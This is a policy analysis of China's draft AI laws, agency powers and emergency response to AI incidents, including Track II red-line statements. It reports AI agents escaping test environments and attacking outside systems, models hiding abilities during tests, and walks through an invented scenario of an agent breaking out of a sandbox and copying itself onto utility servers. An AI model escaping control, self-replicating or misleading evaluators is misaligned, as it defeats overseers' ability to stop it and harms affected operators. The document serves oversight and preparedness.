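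However, the Model Law gives officials more power to stop a dangerous system. If they find a "relatively large risk" (较大风险) in a company's research or services, Article 54 lets them call the company in, demand an explanation and require an outside audit. A company that promises to fix the problem and can prevent harm may continue its work, but the national authority can order the company to stop if the authority thinks harm is possible. Officials could therefore stop a model's training before anything had gone wrong. They could also suspend a company's permit after a major incident, or revoke it if the company failed to make corrections (Article 28). Providers on the negative list must ensure that people can intervene in or take over an autonomous system at any time (Article 50).

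Under the scholars' draft, developers and providers of critical AI "may" interrupt a system when necessary, and must restart it promptly once they have removed the risk. Officials can suspend a business as a punishment for serious violations (Article 82) and seize equipment used for illegal AI activities (Article 65). Neither power applies to a company that has followed every rule but still has a dangerous model, so officials would probably have to use the Emergency Response Law instead. Article 16 lets provincial authorities put a data centre under another operator if "significant risks" arise, but its stated purpose is to keep the centre running.

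### Duties for powerful models

Article 43 of the Model Law requires developers of foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products, to prevent, monitor and handle risks to national security, the public interest and economic order. Developers must also stop serving companies that seriously break the law, publish an annual social responsibility report and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. This body is a useful idea because its members could ask about unreleased models, but the Model Law does not require them to pass their concerns on to the government. The law also does not define a foundation model.

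The scholars' draft counts a foundation model as critical AI if it has reached "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use", but gives no figures. If regulators required a high level on all three measures, a very capable model that few people used might not count. Developers of critical AI must assess its risks at least once a year and report to the authorities (Article 54). The draft's general list of what to assess includes bias, effects on the public and on individuals, ethics review and protective measures, but not help with weapons or resistance to shutdown.

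Article 77 goes furthest, requiring developers of general AI to use "value alignment and other technical means" to make it safe, assess it regularly according to its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the authorities. The draft defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields. Current chatbots arguably meet that definition, although the term in the article's English heading, artificial general intelligence (AGI), might suggest a distant technology.

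Article 77 would require developers to report even when no incident has occurred. For example, a developer that found its unreleased model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus would have to include the finding in its next assessment. Under the Model Law, the same developer would have to manage the risk but would have no clear duty to tell the government. Article 77 does not specify how often developers must assess their models or which capabilities they must test.

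The scholars' draft has large exceptions. Article 95 excludes AI scientific research and "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. A developer could try to describe an unreleased frontier model as research. The open-source exclusion also matters because the most capable Chinese models are often open. A developer that only published a model's weights could be exempt from the duties on emergency plans, incident reports and assessments, though a company that charged for access to its own open model would probably still be covered. The article also leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission.

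### Later drafts, 2025 and 2026

The most useful safety addition in version 3.0 of the Model Law is Article 70, which protects whistleblowers who report potential major harm, security risks or violations such as deliberately distorting safety assessment results. Companies and central government departments must each set up channels for these reports, and anyone who retaliates faces penalties. An engineer could therefore tell officials about a dangerous internal model even if the company had no duty to report it.

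*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, has thirty authors. One of them, Hong Yanqing, later wrote an official explanation of version 2.0 of TC260's Governance Framework.

Extreme risks became more prominent in the scholars' proposals in spring 2026, when Zhou's group published an outline of ten "core changes" for version 4.0, but not the full text. According to AI Safety in China, the outline calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response throughout a foundation model's life. Developers would have to assess and prevent "systemic and catastrophic crises" caused by technical loss of control or by failures that spread between systems. The outline extends these duties to AI agents. It goes well beyond version 1.0, which mentions human control but not catastrophe.

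Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law published a list of ten research topics in the same period. They argue that AI risks, including misuse and loss of control, are changing from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". They want a legal framework with technical safety standards for frontier models, risk warnings, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. The list is a research agenda, so it does not propose deadlines or penalties. Many of the outside experts the university invited to contribute had helped write the Model Law, which suggests that the two camps are converging.

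Legal scholars at Nanjing University released "AI Basic Law 1.0" on 9 April 2026. It is only 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the older drafts. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued in 2025 for four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk regulation, innovation and AI in the public sector. The draft bans uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance (Article 25). Its high-risk category includes activities that affect life and safety, and systems whose capacity for automated decisions or cross-border spread could cause systemic risk (Article 26). According to AI Safety in China, the drafters deliberately left details to later regulations. Incident deadlines and emergency procedures would probably have to wait for those regulations or for the risk statute Chen proposed.

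The newest draft is version 1.0 of an expert draft released in October 2026 by Zhejiang University's law school and three legislative and digital law institutes. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports scholars' view that the draft protects users' rights with specific provisions and responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. The draft's response to these complaints matters for emergency policy because a small company that already files the same information several times may treat an incident report as another routine filing.

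### Where legislation stands

China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans included submitting a draft "AI Law" to the legislature. The 2025 plan replaced this with "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI", according to AI Safety in China (2025). Zhang Linghan disputed that the government was retreating. She argued in two official newspapers that it would first add AI provisions to existing laws and issue "small, fast, and targeted" regulations, with comprehensive legislation to follow eventually.

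An example of this approach is Article 20 on AI, which the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. Under it, the state is to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight, and promote the use of AI in managing cybersecurity. The article is binding, but it appears in a chapter on supporting cybersecurity and gives tasks to the state, not to companies. As *AI Safety in China #23* explains, it creates no new obligations for developers. A company that discovered a dangerous capability would not have to report it under Article 20.

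Official signals in 2026 were mixed at first. In April, two articles in state media argued that conditions for a unified law were "not ripe" and that a systematic AI law was "not advisable". In July, however, the National Development and Reform Commission called for faster work on an AI law, and China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which interviewed two legal scholars, stated in its introduction that China intended to accelerate AI legislation.

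The commission returned to the subject at a press conference on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法). This wording points more clearly than the 2025 plan's to a general law, not just scattered amendments. It could mean a long statute like the Model Law or a short one like the Nanjing draft. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the legislature's 2025 and 2026 work plans both include AI legislation, but the government has not published a draft.

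Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe a greater duty of care as their systems become more autonomous. The scholars' draft would be stricter on critical AI because Article 85 would require providers to prove that they were not at fault. Liability may encourage companies to be careful, but officials cannot rely on it for warning in time to prevent harm.

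### The argument over a single law

Zhou argued for a comprehensive law in a long 2025 essay. According to Concordia AI's summary, he considers China's mixture of principles, sector rules and low-ranking regulations fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly enforced. He rejects the idea of developing AI first and regulating it later, and thinks a law would help China influence international rules. Once the law was in place, he would add a "safety valve" allowing the State Council to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. Zhou cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. He wants strict conditions on the suspension power to stop officials abusing it.

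Under Article 54 of the Model Law, officials deal with one company at a time, whereas the safety valve could apply to every Chinese company at once. For example, the State Council could ban a training method if tests showed that it made models likely to escape. The ban would help only if officials learned of the danger in time, which depends on reporting duties that the drafts leave vague.

Critics of a unified law worry that it would be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. This concern is reasonable, especially for fixed lists of dangerous capabilities or computing thresholds, but it applies less to the basic parts of an emergency system, such as a duty to report, a government contact and a power to suspend. Legislators could put these in a short statute and leave the thresholds to standards that experts update every year.

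Companies and regulators also have different reasons to want consolidation. Companies hope for fewer overlapping procedures, while regulators could impose heavier penalties than a departmental rule allows. A bill that satisfied the companies could remove filing requirements without adding any duties for dangerous models.

Zhou acknowledges that China's legal community has not agreed on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. The drafters debated the issue in a 2024 journal forum, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues). In their introduction, the editors described support for legislation as the mainstream academic view but noted considerable disagreement about the law's goals, structure and specific rules. Even academic agreement might not settle the matter. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that many scholarly debates on AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policymaking.

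Zhou and Zhang Linghan co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with other experts, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. They argue for simplifying and harmonising China's existing rules, possibly through a single law. They credit the current system with encouraging innovation by regulating providers of AI services while exempting scientific research and the release of open-source models. But they recognise that people could misuse open models to cause "extreme risks", and recommend "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. They want Chinese developers to be more open about their safety measures for frontier models and to provide better evidence that these measures work.

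These positions are hard to combine in a statute, because some of the most capable Chinese models are both research projects and open releases. An unconditional exemption would exempt the models that require the most caution. Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin proposed a narrower exemption in May 2025. To qualify, a developer would have to release its model on a non-profit basis, publish more than the weights, disclose its data sources and risk assessments, build in safeguards and fix vulnerabilities that users report. These conditions would improve transparency, but a developer could meet them all and still publish a model that helps people make weapons.

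Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University would base the rules on a model's capability and how widely it could spread. They argue that open models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. Their highest category is for very capable models that would pose a serious threat if used maliciously. They propose a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center, in which companies, safety experts and regulators would agree on common tests. Legislators could use it to decide when an open-source exemption should end, preferably before the developer publishes the weights.

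## Which agencies would lead the response

The main drafts by scholars give emergency duties to an AI authority, but China has not assigned that job to any agency. In an AI emergency today, at least eight bodies could claim a role under laws and plans written for hacking, crime, espionage and disasters.

### What each body could do

| Body | What it could do | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Coordinate ministries, issue red warnings, order companies to stop transmitting unlawful information | Cybersecurity Law; 2017 cybersecurity incident plan |
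| MIIT | Have telecoms and internet companies block malicious addresses and repair flawed products | 2017 measures on threats to the public internet |
| Ministry of Public Security | Investigate crimes, supervise the security of critical infrastructure, issue special orders on computer security in an emergency | Criminal law; State Council regulations of 1994 and 2021 |
| Ministry of State Security | Order companies to stop transmissions or suspend services in urgent espionage cases | Counter-Espionage Law |
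| Ministry of Emergency Management | Coordinate rescue and relief after physical damage | Emergency Response Law |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and Ministry of Science and Technology | Set priorities for infrastructure, computing power and research | Planning and funding powers, with no evident emergency power over AI models |
| The military | Protect its own networks, help civilian authorities when ordered | Emergency Response Law; orders from the State Council and the Central Military Commission |

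The CAC has more political weight than its legal powers suggest, because it is also the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on both that commission and the party's National Security Commission. For this reason, the CAC's threat assessments are likely to reach the top leadership quickly, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of which US and Chinese institutions could take part in bilateral talks on AI safety. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, who would coordinate the response to an AI emergency, also helps run information control as a deputy head of the party's propaganda department.

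The CAC's power to stop a company's activities is clearest in cases involving unlawful content. In a cyber incident it mainly coordinates, while MIIT deals with the telecoms companies and the police investigate.

The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI emergencies in a CAC magazine in September 2026. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he called for closer coordination among departments, new AI laws and an "AI security supervision platform" to monitor risks and give early warning. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. The dangers in these accounts come mostly from foreign powers and hostile users, and neither account says who would run the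 platform. By proposing it in the CAC's magazine, Chen may be offering to cooperate with that agency or seeking part of the work for his own ministry.

The NDRC and the science ministry would matter more before an emergency than during one. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued opinions on AI agents (智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见), a policy document that ranks below a departmental rule. It proposes exploring a system for sharing security information and warnings about the agent supply chain, *Economic Daily* reported. It also calls for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks, according to *The Straits Times*. Neither the police nor the emergency management ministry was among the issuing departments, though both would have a role if a company failed to block its agent.

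The military tracks AI separately. According to Asia Society, groups under the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission monitor commercial breakthroughs in cities such as Shenzhen and Chongqing and connect them to military users. These groups could recognise a powerful new model early, but they report their findings up the military's chain of command, and the public plans don't require anyone to share them with the CAC.

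### The power to shut down and the ability to judge

An official needs no technical training to order a data centre to cut the power, but deciding whether that is necessary, or whether it has worked, requires knowing what the model can do, where its copies might be and whether it could have misled the people testing it.

Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States. The bodies that know most about testing frontier models often lack regulatory or political authority, while those with authority lack the specialists to evaluate them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre can evaluate models but cannot stop a release. In China, no single body both specialises in frontier risks and has authority over content, industry, policing and defence.

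CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It is a network that does not test models itself, though some of its members do, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shanghai laboratory as perhaps the most technically capable of these. The laboratory trains large models, so its engineers know how to examine a model's internal activity and intermediate versions as well as its answers. But there is little public evidence that it can legally demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory decisions. Its models also compete with those it might have to judge, so a rival could reasonably object to handing over the weights of its own models.

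MIIT has some expertise and some authority through CAICT's tests, so the gap between the two is narrower there, but no rule requires the ministry to issue an order after a bad result. CAICT acknowledged in January 2026 that safety testing was becoming harder and that traditional management mechanisms fit AI poorly. Asia Society relies largely on public information, so it could miss any tests that the security services or the military run in secret. Secret expertise would help in an emergency only if the officials in charge knew about it.

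### The CAC's statement of 1 September 2026

Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, gave the clearest recent account of what the CAC worries about. At a press conference on 1 September 2026, Wang listed five challenges, which CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported in Chinese:

- technical weaknesses that make models unreliable and hard to explain;
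- leaps in capability, with a risk of "extreme loss of control" (极端失控风险);
- AI agents with extensive permissions, such as OpenClaw;
- misuse, and effects on ethics and employment;
- "technological hegemony" by certain countries.

Wang said that AI agents at several technology giants had recently bypassed their test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real outside systems. Wang added that risk was moving from "generating harmful content" to "acting autonomously" (从"生成有害内容"向"自主实施行动"). This is a notable change of emphasis for an agency whose rules mostly concern content. Zhuang had promised standards for emergency response in August 2024 but, according to the summary in *AI Safety in China #17*, gave leaks of personal information, false information and copyright violations as examples of misuse.

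The statement is much weaker on biology than English summaries might suggest. Concordia AI headlined its newsletter "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". Wang said that AI had made it easier to enter "high ethical risk" fields such as biology and genetics, but the danger Wang identified was that researchers might breach research ethics. The report of the statement does not mention pathogens or weapons. TC260's Governance Framework does discuss biological weapons, so the omission doesn't show that the CAC is unaware of them.

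Two weeks later, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China assessed the risk of AI helping to make biological weapons. According to Yicai, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated Xi's sentence about measures against loss of control and pointed to the new version of the Framework, but did not address biological weapons. If officials treat biology as a matter of research ethics, a laboratory's worrying test result may go to an ethics committee or the science ministry and never reach an emergency office. This is an inference, but nothing in the public plans would prevent this outcome.

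Under the fifth challenge, Wang accused certain countries of producing false test reports to smear other countries' models. Wang did not name a report, but according to The Straits Times, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute weeks earlier. An agency that suspects foreign test reports are propaganda may respond slowly to a real warning.

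### An agent escapes and copies itself

The following case is invented, but parts of it have recent precedents abroad. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the model repository Hugging Face. According to Xinhua, Anthropic disclosed in September that one of its models had accessed an outside company's systems without permission during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Suppose a Beijing developer is testing an unreleased agent on rented cloud servers in Ningxia. The agent uses a flaw in its test environment to reach the internet. It takes over several servers at a logistics company in Wuhan and an office server at a power utility in Hunan, and copies itself onto them. The electricity stays on, and the agent publishes nothing. The account below is based on existing rules, but how officials would apply them to an AI agent is inference.

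The developer is best placed to notice the first signs, if it monitors the test overnight. The cloud company might see unusual traffic, and the utility's security staff might see a strange login, probably before CNCERT noticed anything. The signs could also go unnoticed for weeks. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, and Australia said it did not hear from the company until September.

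If the authorities have designated the utility as critical infrastructure, it has an hour to report to the police and the National Energy Administration, the department that protects its sector. The logistics company has four hours to report to the provincial CAC office. These deadlines apply only to incidents of the "relatively large" level and above, and a few hijacked servers with no loss of service may fall below that level. The 2021 regulations on critical infrastructure also require operators to report major cybersecurity threats (重大网络安全威胁), which might include an unexplained intruder at a power company.

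The developer's position is less clear. Neither the Interim Measures nor the vulnerability rules clearly cover an unreleased model. The developer should still call the local authorities, because the Emergency Response Law imposes a general duty to report warning signs. But there is no set form, deadline or office for reporting an escaped agent, and the developer may fear a criminal investigation.

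The CAC's Hubei office could therefore receive a report of one hack while the police and energy officials in Hunan receive a report of another. Only the developer would know that both intruders are copies of the same agent. Until it told someone, officials would have little reason to connect the cases or search for a third copy.

The 2017 cybersecurity plan applies because the agent has harmed information systems. With no outage or major data loss, the incident would probably start at one of the two lower levels. Beijing, Ningxia, Hubei and Hunan would each handle part of the case, and the CAC's national office could step in only once it learned that the incident crossed provincial borders. TC260's emergency guide would add nothing, since the developer was not offering a public service.

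**The order to disconnect.** The fastest way to stop the original agent is for the developer to ask the cloud company to suspend its account, which requires no official. The utility and the logistics company can isolate their own servers. If they hesitate, several authorities could intervene:

- MIIT could have telecoms companies block the addresses the agent is using.
- The police could issue a special order (专项通令) on computer security under the 1994 regulations.
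- State security officers could order a suspension if they suspected espionage, which would be a natural first guess after a break-in at a power company.
- Local governments could halt business activities if they declared an emergency and treated it as an accident.
- The State Council could approve temporary limits on communications in a particular area under the Cybersecurity Law, but that power is for major public-order incidents.

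The CAC is the agency most likely to coordinate the response, and it could call a meeting of all these bodies. But it would have to rely on other agencies' powers to act, because its power to order a stop to the transmission of unlawful information would not help here. The agent has not produced any such information.

At least two authorities with different aims would control the utility's server. Energy officials would want the utility to wipe and restore it, while the police would want to preserve it as evidence. If state security took over the investigation, it might also classify the findings, and the logistics company could lose access to information it needed to clean its own network.

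No agency would clearly be responsible for three other tasks. The first is finding every copy of the agent, including any on servers that neither victim owns. The second is examining the agent to learn why it left and whether it could do so again. CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory could probably do this, but they would need the weights, and no published rule sets out how an investigator should get them. The government could try using its general power to demand information from companies in an emergency. The third is deciding whether the developer may resume testing. Once officials lifted the emergency measures, the developer could restart the same agent unless an agency used a power designed for another purpose.

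If the agent disrupted the utility's control systems and caused a blackout, a separate national plan for large power failures would apply, and the emergency management ministry might have to help people trapped in lifts or hospitals without power. Authority over the electricity would then be clearer, but officials could be running separate responses to the blackout and the agent that caused it.

Chinese investigators would have a practical advantage because they could use domestic open models for forensic work without asking a foreign company for permission. Hugging Face used one such model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, to analyse the July intrusion after more restricted American models had proved less useful. A Chinese utility could run a model like this on its own machines the night an incident occurred.

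### Who should lead

The CAC is the obvious candidate because it already runs the cybersecurity plan, controls CNCERT and guides TC260. It also has a direct route to the leadership through the party commission. Developers would have a single contact they could use almost immediately. The arrangement would need no new law, which suits the CAC. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the agency had preferred to work through TC260 instead of rushing out binding rules.

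The main objection to the CAC leading the response is its priorities. In July 2026 Graylin, one of the contributors to the WAIC report, wrote that contacts close to the regulators still defined safety in practice as security and information control. In the same publication Triolo argued that this was beginning to change, and Wang's statement in September supports his view. But the CAC could recognise a new risk long before it retrains its staff to deal with it. It also has little control over hospitals, power plants or laboratories, so it would be poorly placed to lead the response to an epidemic started with a chatbot's help.

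A joint command under the State Council would bring in the ministries that the CAC can't direct. Officials could base it on the national headquarters that the emergency plan already allows, with the CAC, MIIT, the police, state security and the affected sector as members. Once convened, the command could quickly settle the dispute over the utility's server. But convening it could be slow, because somebody must first recognise a national emergency, and in the scenario the first reports look like two local hacks. The command would also need the party leadership's approval to direct the military, and its members would still need someone to explain what the model could do.

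A new agency that could both test models and suspend them would most fully close the gap between expertise and authority, and it would give developers a clear place to report dangerous capabilities before an incident. But staffing it would take years, and existing ministries would have reasons to resist it. Graylin and colleagues describe China's distributed network of evaluators as a deliberate choice that resembles its approach to semiconductors and biotechnology. Asia Society considers a smaller change more likely, in which the talks with Washington push China to concentrate testing in a few empowered members of CnAISDA.

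It would probably work best for the CAC to lead at first and for a joint command to take over under conditions agreed in advance, which could include an agent found on critical infrastructure, copies in more than one province or a failed shutdown command. The scenario would meet the first two conditions within hours, whether or not the power had failed. A designated laboratory should have the right to obtain and examine the model from the first hour. CAICT may be an easier choice than the Shanghai laboratory, which competes with the companies it would examine. But CAICT would need more experience with frontier models and some independence from its ministry, which is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow.

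## Joint statements by Chinese and foreign scientists

China has not named a body to lead the response to an AI emergency, but some of its best-known AI scientists have asked every government to do so. They made the request through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and foreign experts agree on a joint statement. This is Track II diplomacy, in which scientists and other non-officials from different countries discuss matters of state. The statements have no legal force. They concern loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks, and barely cover unlawful content, the main focus of China's binding AI rules.

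According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), four computer scientists convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI, now organises the dialogues.

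### Five meetings, 2023 to 2026

The names in the table come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, from Tsinghua University.

| Meeting | Some Chinese signatories | Red lines | Preparedness and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang, Zeng Yi | Proposed but not defined | Registration of powerful models; governments track incidents |
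| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | The same four, with Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng | Five, listed below | Registration of models and training runs |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Yao, Xue, Fu, Zhang Hongjiang, Zeng and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie | The Beijing lines, with early-warning thresholds | National authorities, incident reporting, emergency plans and an international body |
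| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu and Wei Kai of CAICT | Global limits on AI behaviour that others can verify | Safety tests, and monitoring before and after release |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Cyber-capability thresholds that trigger tests and delays | Sharing of information on AI-enabled cyber threats |

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the first meeting to 18–20 October 2023. The organisers' site gives 31 October, which is probably when they published the statement. The statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommends that governments be able to shut down a system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies.

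IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, defines five lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
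- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross the other four lines.

The fifth line would cover a model that hides its abilities during a test, behaviour that TC260 described in version 3.0 of its Governance Framework in 2026. The fourth line is harder to apply. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked autonomously, but the statement does not assign anyone to decide whether the losses from such an attack are "serious".

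The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration was meant to show governments what the most advanced AI in their territory could do and give them ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. Unlike registration under the Interim Measures, it would cover unreleased models. The statement does not include a duty to report incidents or an emergency plan.

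In May 2024 Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue joined a more detailed appeal in the journal *Science*. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024) calls on regulators to require incident reporting, whistleblower protection and registration of frontier systems. It also says governments should be ready to license the most capable systems and halt their development. Tsinghua's public policy school published the article with a Chinese translation that leaves out incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The translation also renders "license" as "manage" (管理), though it keeps the power to halt development. It is loose throughout, so these changes may be careless, but a Chinese official who read only that version would have missed the call for incident reporting, which is the request most relevant to emergencies.

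### The Venice statement

The participants went to Venice to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In Tobin's report for *The New York Times*, Gillian Hadfield, a governance scholar at Johns Hopkins University, asked "who are you going to call?" if a catastrophe struck in six months or if models began to improve themselves.

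IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes three stages. First, each state should set up authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its own territory. Those authorities should then write a global contingency plan together. In the longer term, states should create an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

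An international body would bring the national authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures. The statement lists model registration, disclosure and "tripwires". It does not define a tripwire, but the term usually means a condition, agreed in advance, that triggers a response. Experts and the authorities would set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Later, the body could check whether states were enforcing the rules on their developers, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance.

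Developers would have duties before any incident. A model below the early-warning thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. After release, monitoring could include a central database of incidents and automatic checks that shut a model down if someone ran it outside the conditions it was designed for.

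If a Chinese company found that its unreleased model could copy itself to outside servers, the government would already know about the model under the Venice proposals. The test result could trigger a response even if nobody had been hurt, and an official would have a foreign counterpart to warn. TC260's emergency guide provides none of this. However, the Venice statement sets no deadlines or severity levels, does not define an incident, and does not say how much a national authority would have to tell its foreign counterparts. That last point would probably be the hardest to negotiate.

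Futurism criticised the statement for being vague about the risks. That is fair for the Venice text on its own, which mentions loss of control and malicious use without describing either, but the red lines it adopts from the Beijing statement are more specific.

### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai statement warned, with examples, that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that earlier statements had placed these risks largely in the future. The Shanghai signatories wanted mandatory safety evaluations, research on AI that is safe by design, and an international body to coordinate standards and verification for the red lines.

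The London statement is narrower and more urgent. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in English and Chinese. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain, within a year, some cyberattack capabilities that previously only states had. The English text calls some damage "likely", while the official Chinese translation calls it hard to avoid (难以避免).

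The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds for cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay release, and to write them into a legal compact. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could repair flaws first. For biology, authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous models, and companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen orders.

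The London statement also contains the series' most practical request on information sharing. It asks governments and industry to exchange indicators of AI-enabled cyber threats, such as the addresses or account patterns attackers use. It calls arrangements between the leading AI countries "essential" and gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. China's 2021 vulnerability rules limit what foreigners can be told about security flaws, which would hinder some of this sharing.

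### Who the Chinese signatories are

Yao leads Tsinghua's AI college and won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, chaired the expert committee that wrote the science ministry's 2019 principles for AI governance. Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, which hosted the 2024 meeting in Beijing. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, served on a United Nations advisory body on AI and has briefed the Security Council.

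According to MIRI, Yao, Xue and Zeng also help lead CnAISDA. In July 2025 an official from a centre under the NDRC said that institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI says this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed the government's support. These scientists therefore have a recognised place in the official discussion of AI safety, but no power over companies.

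Two of the Shanghai signatories are closer to daily policy work. Wei Kai directs CAICT's AI institute, and Hu Naying, also of CAICT, chairs a governance group in the AI Industry Alliance.

### How far the statements influenced Chinese policy

Several later Chinese texts resemble the Venice proposals. The evidence of a connection varies.

| Venice request | Later Chinese text | Evidence of a link |
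|---|---|---|
| National authority for AI incidents | AI entry in the National Emergency Response Plan (February 2025), with no new authority | Sequence only |
| Incident reporting and contingency plans | TC260's emergency guide (September 2025), advice to companies | Sequence only |
| Early-warning thresholds | Yellow lines of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (July 2025), voluntary | Staff of the laboratory signed at Venice |
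| Safety assurance from developers | Industry commitments (December 2024 and July 2025), voluntary | CAICT staff signed at Shanghai |
| International body | CnAISDA (February 2025), a domestic network; WAICO (proposed July 2025) | Three signatories help lead CnAISDA; no documented link to WAICO |

The Venice statement is dated 8 September 2024. TC260 published version 1.0 of its Governance Framework the next day, so it must have drafted the framework's clause on incidents and emergencies before the scientists agreed their text. TC260's emergency guide, which followed a year later, carried out TC260's own plan, and the order of events is poor evidence that the Venice statement influenced it.

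Researchers from the Shanghai laboratory may have brought the idea of yellow lines to Venice. According to Concordia AI, Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, proposed yellow and red lines at the World AI Conference in July 2024, two months before scientists in Venice adopted early-warning thresholds.

According to the organisers, participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing in 2024 and again in Shanghai in 2025. The organisers, who have an interest in reporting a good reception, say the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". Just before the 2025 conference, Yao and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Hinton also met a vice-minister of science and technology. The official summaries of both meetings mention safety in general terms but not which risks the scientists raised.

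In his July 2026 speech, Xi referred to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which DigiChina's *Forum* reads as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves. TC260's Framework uses the same two terms for classes of risk, so Xi's speechwriters are more likely to have taken them from there than from the dialogues.

The Carnegie Endowment thinks that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that leaders' immediate priority was economic growth through AI. That would explain why Chinese institutions have adopted the scientists' language on testing and cooperation more readily than their requests for mandatory approval.

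### Other unofficial channels

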